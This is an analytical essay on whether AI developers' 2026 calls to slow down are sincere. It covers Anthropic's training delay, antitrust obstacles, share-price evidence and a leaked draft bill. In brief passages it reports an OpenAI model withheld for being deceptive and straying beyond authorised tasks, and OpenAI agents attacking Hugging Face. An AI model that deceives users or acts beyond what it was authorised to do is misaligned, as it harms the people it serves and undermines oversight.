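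Amodei was describing a loss to Anthropic, while Lifland was describing a benefit to everyone else. A delay that hurts the company can be a convincing signal even if it does little for safety. Here, though, the research that reduces the safety benefit must also reduce the commercial loss, so the sacrifice is probably much smaller than six weeks of Anthropic's lead.

The pause might show nothing about Anthropic's willingness to slow down. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another reader replied that if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would expose it. That is a good reason to doubt an outright lie, and a company with public shareholders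 also risks a lawsuit if it misleads them about something important. But if the gap was already in Anthropic's schedule, there would be no lie to expose. METR's staff may be able to tell whether the computers would otherwise have been busy. The delay ends when the run starts in January, and it does not oblige Anthropic to delay the model after that.

### Fourteen days before using a new model

Anthropic's other November promise does apply to later models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how waiting would affect when superintelligence arrives. The last column of the table shows its figures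 beside Lifland's. All these estimates assume that developers keep to the wait throughout the period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

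The effects are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. They are still much larger than the effect of the training delay, since the wait recurs with every new model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that six more generations of Claude would yield only 84 extra days, and called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

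The wait is an instalment cost, meaning one that Anthropic bears repeatedly over time, and it will grow. As AI does more of the research, each fortnight without the newest model will slow Anthropic's research more, so the company will be most tempted to abandon the promise when it matters most. Anthropic also decides when training has ended and which models count as advancing the frontier. METR's team could check how staff use a new model, but Amodei described the wait as an experiment, so Anthropic could end it without breaking its word.

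An innocent explanation is that Anthropic is trying out a rule before asking Congress to impose a stricter one. Lifland sees some value in the practice. A cynic would answer that two weeks is little to give up to look like a company that follows its own advice. More generally, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. He also quotes Amodei as opposing any law that would shield AI companies from lawsuits in return for complying with safety rules. A company that wanted to make promises without sacrificing much would have welcomed such a law.

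### OpenAI holds back a model and a share sale

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

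OpenAI thus gave up sales of a nearly finished product while competing closely with Anthropic. This was a sunk cost, because OpenAI can't recover October's revenue, but the loss lasted only weeks because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A generous reading is that OpenAI's tests worked and the company acted on them, but it may have been protecting its business, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them and a second accident so soon after the attack on Hugging Face would have been ruinous. The public depends largely on OpenAI's account of its own tests. The decision doesn't commit OpenAI to anything about its next model, although the company would now look worse if it released one that failed the same tests.

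Altman also said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. A company that expects to slow down might well want to avoid new shareholders who have paid for rapid growth. But it may have been a bad time to sell anyway, because AI stocks were falling and OpenAI was losing money. Outsiders can see that no sale has taken place, but they don't know the reason. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, the cost of the delay is reducible, because OpenAI can change its mind without owing anyone anything and sell the shares later, perhaps at a better price.

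### The White House Accord sets dates

On 29 September the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic noted that these included working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

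Dates make a promise easier to check. In January, any journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. The companies include Meta, which had refused to join the calls for pacing. But a company can hire an auditor without slowing down, and the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to apply.

Audits are a sensible first step if the companies intend to accept limits later, since nobody can enforce a limit without them. They are also about the mildest commitment a company could offer in the hope of avoiding a strict law, and Anthropic had already begun to meet it. A company that missed the deadline would face no fine for breaking its voluntary promise, but it would annoy a government that can make trouble for it in other ways.

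### Promises that depend on what others do

Many of the developers' offers in 2026 were conditional. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to join a slowdown or pause if its leading rivals could be shown to be holding back too. Gizmodo called the wording "extremely hedged".

A sincere developer has good reason to add such a condition, because if it stopped alone, a less careful rival might take the lead. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on the delay, illustrated this with invented odds. If AI goes well 80% of the time when a careful company builds it first and 60% of the time when a careless one does, the careful company makes the world more dangerous by dropping out. Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the disaster, whatever its rivals do.

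But an insincere developer loses nothing by making the same conditional promise if it expects that the condition will never be met. The developer in deadlock from the first explanation gets 2.1 from a joint race and 0 from a joint pause. Suppose a promise to join a verified pause earns it goodwill worth 0.2, and it would have to keep the promise if such a pause became possible. It gains from promising as long as the chance of a verified pause is below about 9%. Above that, it does better to stay silent. A worried developer would make the promise whatever the chance, because it wants the pause.

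A conditional promise is therefore a better test of sincerity the more likely its condition is to be met. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and three decades later it is still not in force. Anthropic's condition in June was also demanding, because it required several developers in several countries to stop on the same terms.

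A developer's efforts to bring about the condition are more informative than its promise. Embedded evaluators count in Anthropic's favour because they supply part of the verification that a joint slowdown needs. Amodei's September plan also asked for coordination among companies in democratic countries before any agreement with China, which is an easier condition to meet than the June one. Lifland and his colleagues would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

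Some conditions are too vague for anyone but the company to apply. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2025) observed in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the charter does not define such a project or what counts as close. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and only Anthropic can say when that has happened. Conditions can also release a company from restraint. Dawn reported that in February Anthropic changed its promise to hold back potentially dangerous AI so that the promise no longer applies if rivals are close to matching it.

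### Why the developers ask the government instead of each other

Rivals could solve many of these problems with a contract that defined the condition, named an inspector and set a penalty. In the United States, such a contract might be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harms against its benefits, but they rule some kinds illegal without that weighing, including most agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

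Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and its rivals should pause related work until adequate safeguards are in place. They described four versions, and the table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk in each.

| Version | What holds developers to the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
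| Voluntary | Public pressure | Little |
| Agreement | A contract between the developers | High, because courts may condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's own contract with the auditor | Easier to defend, but still real |
| Legal requirement | The law | None |

The first two rows show that the commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a private pause believable are also what a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement exists. A good motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general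 who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

Asking for a law is legally much safer for developers than agreeing among themselves to slow down. In 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to lobby together, even if they hope to hurt a rival. But in 1988 the court denied this protection to a maker of steel conduit that had packed a private standards body's meeting with its supporters to keep out a plastic alternative. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore safely ask Congress to slow them both down, but could be sued for agreeing to do it themselves. The same risk led the cigarette makers to ask for antitrust protection in 1969. It gives both honest developers and would-be cartels a reason to lobby the government.

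The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, six days after their leaders publicly supported slowing down. The subscribers alleged that this support amounted to an illegal agreement. This is difficult to prove, because courts require evidence of an agreement and do not infer one merely from rivals behaving alike. But a public offer to slow down if rivals do may still carry legal risk, because it resembles an offer that regulators have acted against. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a call with investors to offer a competitor terms for ending a price war.

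Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman was right about much of that work. Any developer is free to slow down alone, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models without a waiver. But a waiver for safety talks would not obviously permit a joint limit on development. Developers need legal protection before they can make a binding deal, so an insincere developer can use the lack of protection as an excuse not to make one. If the government grants too much protection, such a developer can use it as cover for a cartel.

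The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead takes a similar view, and wants any protection to be narrow enough that companies can't hide ordinary collusion behind it. Guidance would tell developers what federal officials consider acceptable, but neither guidance nor a president's encouragement would stop a state or a group of customers from suing. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had tacitly approved of it. A statute that ordered developers to stop at specified levels of capability would largely remove the problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. In June, Felstead called this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

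## Which observations could tell the explanations apart

Developers motivated by fear, profit or a desire for public approval might all ask Congress for a rule. They would differ more in which rule they wanted, what they told lawmakers in private, and what they did when a rival slowed down or overtook them. The table shows how a developer would behave if it had only one of these motives. A dagger marks cells in the same row where two motives lead to much the same behaviour.

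| What to observe | It fears the danger | It wants to profit from the rules | It wants to please an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that burden the speaker most | Supports them if they reduce the danger † | Opposes them | Supports them in public if they are popular † |
| Exemptions for small firms | Accepts them for weak models only † | Accepts them for weak competitors only † | Accepts them if its audience likes them |
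| Private lobbying | Asks for the same rules as in public † | Asks for the same rules as in public, if they hurt rivals more † | Asks for weaker rules than in public |
| Conduct once a rival's restraint is verified | Slows down if the danger is great, and otherwise races unless cheating is punished † | Races unless cheating is punished † | Slows down as far as its audience can see |
| After gaining or losing the lead | Changes its position little unless the danger changes † | Wants a freeze when ahead and opposes one when behind | Changes its position only if its audience does † |

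No single observation in the table separates all three motives, because two of them predict the same thing in every row (marked with daggers), but combining two observations might. One such combination is what a developer says in public and what it tells lawmakers in private about a rule that would burden it more than anyone else. A developer motivated by fear supports the rule in both places. One motivated by profit opposes it in private and has no reason to praise it in public. One that only wants public approval praises it in public and tries to weaken it in private.

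Outsiders could use this comparison to check Amodei's claim in the August exchange (Fortune, 2026) that Anthropic's proposals put frontier companies at a disadvantage. Anyone can read the proposals and estimate whom they would hurt. If he is right, that counts against the profit motive as an explanation, but a company that expected a popular bill to fail could also safely support it, even if the bill would hurt the company.

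Real companies have mixed motives and make mistakes. A sincere developer may oppose a costly rule because it thinks the rule is useless, and a greedy one may misjudge who would bear the cost.

### Sacks's dare

On 12 September, David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, which he meant as a quicker test of their motives. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, was sympathetic to the dare and stressed that the companies don't need the government's permission to slow down.

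That much is true, and people who want regulation had made a similar demand. On 3 September, Gounardes, Bores and other legislators from New York, Illinois and California appealed directly to the developers in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (2026). Sacks was less worried about the technology than they were. He said of the alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

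The dare works as a test only if a sincere developer is more likely to accept it than an insincere one. But in the race model from the first explanation, even a developer that wanted a joint pause would not stop while its rival raced. It could refuse the dare for the reason Sacks himself gave. Berkowitz reports that Sacks was among those who spent that Saturday arguing that a slowdown lets less careful adversaries catch up.

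Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is sincere. She expects a sincere developer to stop alone 10% of the time, perhaps because its leaders are unusually frightened, and an insincere one 2% of the time. Her estimate that the developer is sincere would fall only to 48% if it refused a dare to stop alone, but would rise to 83% if it stopped. Refusing is therefore much weaker evidence of insincerity than stopping is of sincerity.

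Smaller steps are weaker evidence because they are easier to take. As with the safety delays in the third explanation, a step is informative only if an insincere developer would not take it for the goodwill alone. An observer would have to know what the developer gave up and how much goodwill it earned to learn anything from OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face breach, or from Anthropic's six-week delay. The dare also weakens such evidence, because the more people accept Sacks's test, the more goodwill any visible step will earn.

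A fairer test would be for the government to offer both companies the same slowdown, with the same inspectors, penalties for cheating and protection from antitrust law, so that neither had an excuse for refusing. A developer in deadlock, which prefers a joint race to a joint pause, would then have to refuse or give up the race it preferred. Acceptance would not prove that a developer was frightened, because one that wanted to spend less on the race would also accept.

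### Comparing talk with later conduct

Researchers can also check whether companies behave differently after they speak publicly. The best model for such a study is research on airlines. In July 2015, the Washington Post reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether large American airlines had colluded to limit seats and keep fares high. Passengers sued, alleging that executives had coordinated publicly by telling investors about their "capacity discipline", which meant limiting seats even when demand was rising.

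Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021) tested this allegation in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*. They collected transcripts of the quarterly earnings calls that 11 airlines held with analysts between late 2002 and 2016. Some executives used the exact phrase "capacity discipline", while others expressed the idea in different words. To catch the second group, the economists used software to find 248 transcripts in which "capacity" appeared along with "demand" or "GDP", read them all, and counted only the 105 that all three agreed qualified. Capacity discipline came up in 41% of the calls held by the seven "legacy" carriers, which include American, Delta and United.

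They then looked at how many seats each airline offered on each route in the three months after a call. An airline's executives say the same thing to everybody in a given quarter, but the airline faces different rivals on different routes. On one route, all of its legacy rivals may also have talked about capacity discipline, while on another only some had. Aryal and colleagues could therefore compare routes while allowing for each airline's usual capacity on a route, its overall capacity that quarter, and trends at each airport.

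| Who had talked about capacity discipline | Difference in seats offered |
|---|---|
| Every legacy carrier on a route with at least two | −2.02% |
| Only the airline itself | +1.72% |
| Every legacy carrier but one | −0.22% (no clear effect) |
| Every legacy carrier except the airline itself | −0.10% (no clear effect) |
| An airline with the route to itself | +0.27% (no clear effect) |

A 2% cut is more than half the typical capacity change on comparable routes, which was 3.67%. The other rows are more useful for working out why executives talked. If they had simply been telling investors about their own plans, airlines that talked alone and airlines with no competitors on the route would also have cut seats, but neither group did.

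The study does not prove collusion, as its authors acknowledge, because executives chose when to talk and may have had reasons the data do not capture. The result is also somewhat fragile, since the effect disappeared when the economists treated all of a city's airports as one market and returned only when they left out New York and Washington. Fares were about 0.6% higher where every legacy carrier had talked, but that estimate is imprecise.

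A similar study of AI developers would record each public call for caution and then track training runs, computing use and release dates. If a developer's call announced its own plans, it would slow down even if its rivals had not made similar calls. If the calls helped developers coordinate, each would slow down only after its rivals had also called for caution. If the calls were meant only for an audience, no developer would slow down.

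The second pattern suggested a cartel among the airlines, but it wouldn't among AI developers, because two frightened developers in an assurance game also slow down only when each expects the other to. To distinguish them from a cartel, a researcher would have to find out what they did with the money and computers that the slowdown freed. Developers worried about safety would presumably put much of this into safety work, while a cartel would keep the savings.

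AI also offers far less data to compare. The airline study used 841,991 observations, one for each airline on each route in each month. AI has a handful of leading developers, all in the same race. The closest equivalent of a separate route may be a separate kind of model. If a company warned about autonomous agents and then delayed its agents while releasing image generators on schedule, its conduct would match its words. Even so, a study would need years of such cases.

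### What share prices can show

Investors lose money if they misjudge who will gain from a rule, so their trades contain information about who is likely to gain. In an event study, a researcher picks a day on which news made a rule more likely and estimates how much each share price would have moved without the news, usually based on how the whole market moved. The rest of the price change is the estimated effect of the news. If a rule would protect the leading developers from competition, their shares should rise that day and the shares of newer competitors should fall.

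Share prices can show which companies investors expect to profit from a rule, but not why a company asked for it. A developer that wanted the rule for safety might also profit from it, so a rise in its shares would not prove that profit was its motive. A fall would be better evidence that it wanted the rule for safety, unless its executives expected to profit and investors disagreed.

The September appeals came on a Saturday, and markets reacted on Monday, 14 September. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares, so the evidence of a reaction comes from the shares of their suppliers, investors and competitors. The table combines closing prices from *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) with morning prices from *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

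| Company | Its part in the race | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips to developers | −3.4% at the close |
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% at the close |
| SpaceX | Develops AI, and Musk backed Amodei | −2% at the close |
| Alphabet | Owns Google DeepMind, whose chair backed Amodei | Almost +2% in the morning |
| Microsoft | Builds data centres for AI | +1.6% in the morning |
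| Meta | Develops AI, and Zuckerberg opposes coordinated pacing | About +1.4% in the morning |

Alphabet and Meta rose together and SpaceX fell, whereas the capture explanation would predict gains for the companies that backed the call and losses for those that didn't. The clearer division was between companies that sell computing equipment and companies that buy it. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and rely on the ones they had. This fits the theory that a slowdown would let developers save money.

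Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and other developers to use the time to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In Luria's view, Meta gains because it can spend less. In Ives's view, Meta gains at the leaders' expense, which is the opposite of what capture predicts. Meta's share price is consistent with both views.

It is also unclear how much the weekend changed the chance of a law. President Trump played down the need for his administration to restrain AI, and Luria said that until developers announced a moratorium on training, "they're not actually slowing down." Other news could also have moved the markets. Oil rose above $108 a barrel that morning, and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds reached 5%. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. SoftBank's large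 fall came after Altman said OpenAI would probably not sell shares until the next year, which would delay SoftBank's returns with or without AI regulation.

The other half of the prediction, that newer competitors would lose, is even harder to check. The critics in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) think the rules would sideline American companies that favour open-source models, but many of those companies are startups without listed shares.

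Anthropic's own shares were already trading when Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November. They rose about 7% at the open (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They closed up 15.86%, adding $190 billion to the company's value since the previous trading day (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). The Nasdaq index rose 1.45%. If Anthropic's shares normally moved in step with the index, that would leave about 14 percentage points of the rise unexplained.

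The rise in Anthropic's share price does not clearly show that caution benefits a developer, because it had other possible causes. 정 reported the view that the safety measures had increased trust in the company, but also mentioned bargain hunters and a Reuters report that Anthropic had found a weakness in a new kind of encryption. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) attributed the rise mainly to the encryption rumours, which had spread over the weekend. Shares in the cybersecurity companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also rose that day, by 11.9% and 10.1%, and a delay at Anthropic probably does not explain those gains.

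A jump of this size was also not very unusual for Anthropic. Its shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had fallen into the $70s the week before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) notes that they had also risen about 11% on the Friday, before Amodei published anything.

Even on a quiet day, the announcement would have been a poor test of capture because it contained several pieces of news. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Amodei announced the delay and also asked for mandatory testing and a power to block the training of some models. Investors may have liked the delay and disliked the proposed law, or the reverse.

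A better study would use many events. Suppose a law would raise a leader's value by 10%, and a committee vote lifts the law's chance of passing from 20% to 30%. The leader's shares should then rise by about 1%. If they typically move by 4% a day for other reasons, nobody could detect the effect of one vote. It would take about 64 such votes for the average rise to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The researcher should also choose the days before looking at the prices, because there is usually enough news to find an event that seems to explain any jump.

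### When the lead or the inspection changes

In a third kind of study, researchers would look for an event that changed a developer's place in the race without changing the danger, such as a data centre fire that set the leader back several months. They would then check whether the developer still wanted the same rules.

Suppose a fire makes the leading developer lose its lead, and a researcher scores each developer's support for a freeze from 0 to 10 before and after. The former leader's score drops from 8 to 3, while its rival's drops from 7 to 6. The rival's 1-point drop may reflect something else, such as an election, that lowered both scores. That leaves 4 points of the former leader's drop that the loss of the lead might explain.

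Critics already make a looser version of this argument about Anthropic. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* says the company's founders left OpenAI because they thought AI was moving too fast, then sped up, took the lead, and may now get rules that lock in that lead. But by this account Amodei and his colleagues were already urging a slowdown in late 2020, when they had no lead to protect. Their stated position has changed less than we would expect if profit were the motive. Their conduct has changed more than their position, but a sincere developer may also race while asking for rules.

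In practice, the lead and the danger tend to change together, because a developer usually takes the lead by building a more capable model. Other events can also explain a change of position. Musk joined a push against federal vetting of AI models in May, Fortune (2026) reported, and backed Amodei in September. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between those dates, so his change of mind may have had nothing to do with SpaceXAI's place in the race. Hassabis supported pacing when Google was well behind, and in November, when it had nearly caught up, he endorsed the British prime minister's appeal. The appeal was too vague to require any sacrifice from Google, so his endorsement is weak evidence that his position stayed the same.

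If a developer lost its lead through an accident such as a fire, with nothing else changed, and then stopped supporting a pause, that would not prove it had wanted one only to stay ahead. In the models from the first explanation, whether a frightened developer wanted a pause also depended on its place in the race. The test is more useful as evidence against that motive than for it, because a developer that lost its lead and still wanted a pause probably hadn't wanted it just to stay ahead.

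Changes in verification offer a more direct test, because developers have said they need to be able to check on each other. If evaluators could show Anthropic and OpenAI that they had both slowed down, neither could keep citing uncertainty about the other as its reason to race. A developer might still want penalties for cheating, which it would need if the game were a prisoner's dilemma. But if lawmakers introduced those penalties and the developer then added another condition, its sincerity would be much harder to believe.

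The White House's deadline for hiring auditors is of limited use to researchers because all six companies face the same date, leaving few similar companies without auditors for comparison. If the companies had hired auditors at different times, a researcher could have seen whether each one's behaviour changed when its rivals' auditors arrived. Anthropic's evaluators started earlier, in October, but one company's head start of a few weeks provides little evidence.

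### What the companies could disclose

Companies already hold many of the records required for these tests. The most useful may be lobbying drafts, meaning the texts a company sends to lawmakers and the changes it requests. American lobbying reports list the issues a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but they don't have to include what it asked for. The drafts would show whether a developer that praised a strict rule in public had privately tried to weaken it or proposed an exemption that suited its own business.

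Board papers from before a company called for caution or regulation could show what its directors expected to gain or lose. A forecast of how many competitors a licensing rule would eliminate would suggest a profit motive, and an estimate of the chance of losing control of a model would suggest fear, though a board might well have read both. Papers from before the public argument began would be the most reliable, because directors who expect outsiders to read their papers will write with those readers in mind.

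Compute records show which projects used a company's chips and when. They could show whether Anthropic's training delay was already in its schedule, and whether the chips were used for safety work or for improving the next model by other means. They are also the riskiest records to publish, because a rival could learn how a model was built and companies in a cartel could catch members that broke their agreement. A regulator or an independent auditor could examine the records in confidence and publish only the answer to a specific question, such as whether a company had started a large training run before a given date.

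Courts and investigators can obtain some records without a company's consent. In the airline case, the Justice Department demanded the airlines' communications with each other, with Wall Street analysts and with major shareholders, going back to January 2010. The chatbot subscribers who sued over the September appeals may seek similar records if their case reaches discovery.

A developer could publish its lobbying drafts without waiting for a court or a rival to act, and would reveal little or no research. If its private requests matched its speeches, it would have a good reason to publish the drafts. It might still refuse, since lawmakers often prefer to negotiate in confidence, but refusing would be harder to excuse than turning down Sacks's dare, because publishing would not make it lose the race.

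## What the companies' lobbying and past promises show

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked, confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals Anthropic had been making to lawmakers since June. Outsiders can now compare what the company asked for in public with what it showed lawmakers.

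### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June, Amodei had proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An Anthropic company page with the same title added a condition about state laws. The table compares these public positions with the October draft.

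| Question | Public position in June | Draft bill in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| When may the government block a model? | When it presents unacceptable risks in the four areas | When it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
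| Who decides? | The government, with safeguards against political favouritism | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| What happens to state laws on frontier AI? | They stand unless Congress passes something at least as strong as Anthropic's framework | The federal law overrides them |

According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model might hurt its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the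 cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The attack on the internet that Amodei feared in September would do far more than $1 billion in damage, but a judge might well decide that a danger six months away is not "imminent."

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. He also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the bill.

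A company that mainly wanted public approval would behave much like this. But Anthropic also had a reason to fear the people who would enforce the rules. Earlier in 2026, it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. After that, Anthropic could sincerely want regulation and still want a judge to check the regulator's power over it.

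Suppose an observer begins with a 50% chance that Anthropic wants the rules it praises in public. She thinks a company that wants the rules would circulate a draft like this 40% of the time, and a company that only wants credit for supporting them would do so 80% of the time. The leak then lowers her estimate to 33%. If she accepts fear of the government as a good excuse for the draft and raises the 40% to 70%, her estimate falls only to 47%.

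The excuse does not explain the whole bill. The states had not punished Anthropic, yet the draft would have overridden their frontier AI laws and, as Hashim reports, stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The bill looks most like pre-emption, since a mild federal law would have blocked stricter state laws, and only Congress could have strengthened it afterwards. It does not look like an attempt to raise rivals' costs, because easy audits and a rarely used power to block models would spare Meta and Google as much as Anthropic.

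Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on security, escaped models and automated research, and thinks they improve on the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Those provisions reflect Anthropic's worries about runaway AI research. The company seems to have wanted rules about that danger while giving regulators as little discretion as possible.

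### What the companies asked of earlier laws

Anthropic had shown the same preference two years earlier. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models costing over $100 million to train to write safety plans, and would have let the state sue them. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he stopped short of endorsing it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

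OpenAI's opposition is awkward because Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license the most capable models. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier safety. That argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had then pressed for binding federal rules. Instead, in March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state laws if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government.

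| Law | Who bears the main duties | What Anthropic did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Signed the code of practice in 2025 | Argued in 2022 that such models should not count as high-risk by default, and signed the code in 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Asked for weaker enforcement, then leaned in favour | Opposed it |
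| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Endorsed it | Asked California to accept compliance with the EU code or a federal agreement instead |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Criticised an early version and supported the final one | Supported the final one |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Large frontier developers | Supported it | Says every state law should require independent audits, as this one does |

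All these laws put their main duties on large developers, so they would bind Anthropic and OpenAI more than a startup. This makes the companies' support for them hard to explain as an attempt to crush small competitors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, even objected that the fines in an early version of the RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies, although the bill applied only to developers that had spent heavily on training. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

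But supporting several of these laws required little sacrifice. SB 53 makes developers publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic had already published its framework in 2023. The Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. SB 1047 was a harder test of the companies' support because it would have exposed them to lawsuits, and none of the four supported it as introduced.

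Amodei explains the change in his June essay. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed the important ones. Anthropic therefore supported transparency first and binding rules once the evidence was clear. This fits the first explanation, in which a developer asks for more regulation as the danger grows. It also fits the second, because Anthropic trailed OpenAI in 2024 and led in June 2026, and a leader has more to gain from restraining the race.

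OpenAI's record in Europe is mixed. Abiri cites a May 2023 Reuters report that Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Altman withdrew the threat within days. As OpenAI had asked, the final Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but it did impose extra duties on the largest ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

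Meta's record is the most consistent of the four, and at least some of its opposition had an obvious business reason. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down models under their control and held them responsible for some dangerous modifications made by others. Those duties burden open-weight developers most, and Meta was one at the time. Its objection is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous it thought AI was.

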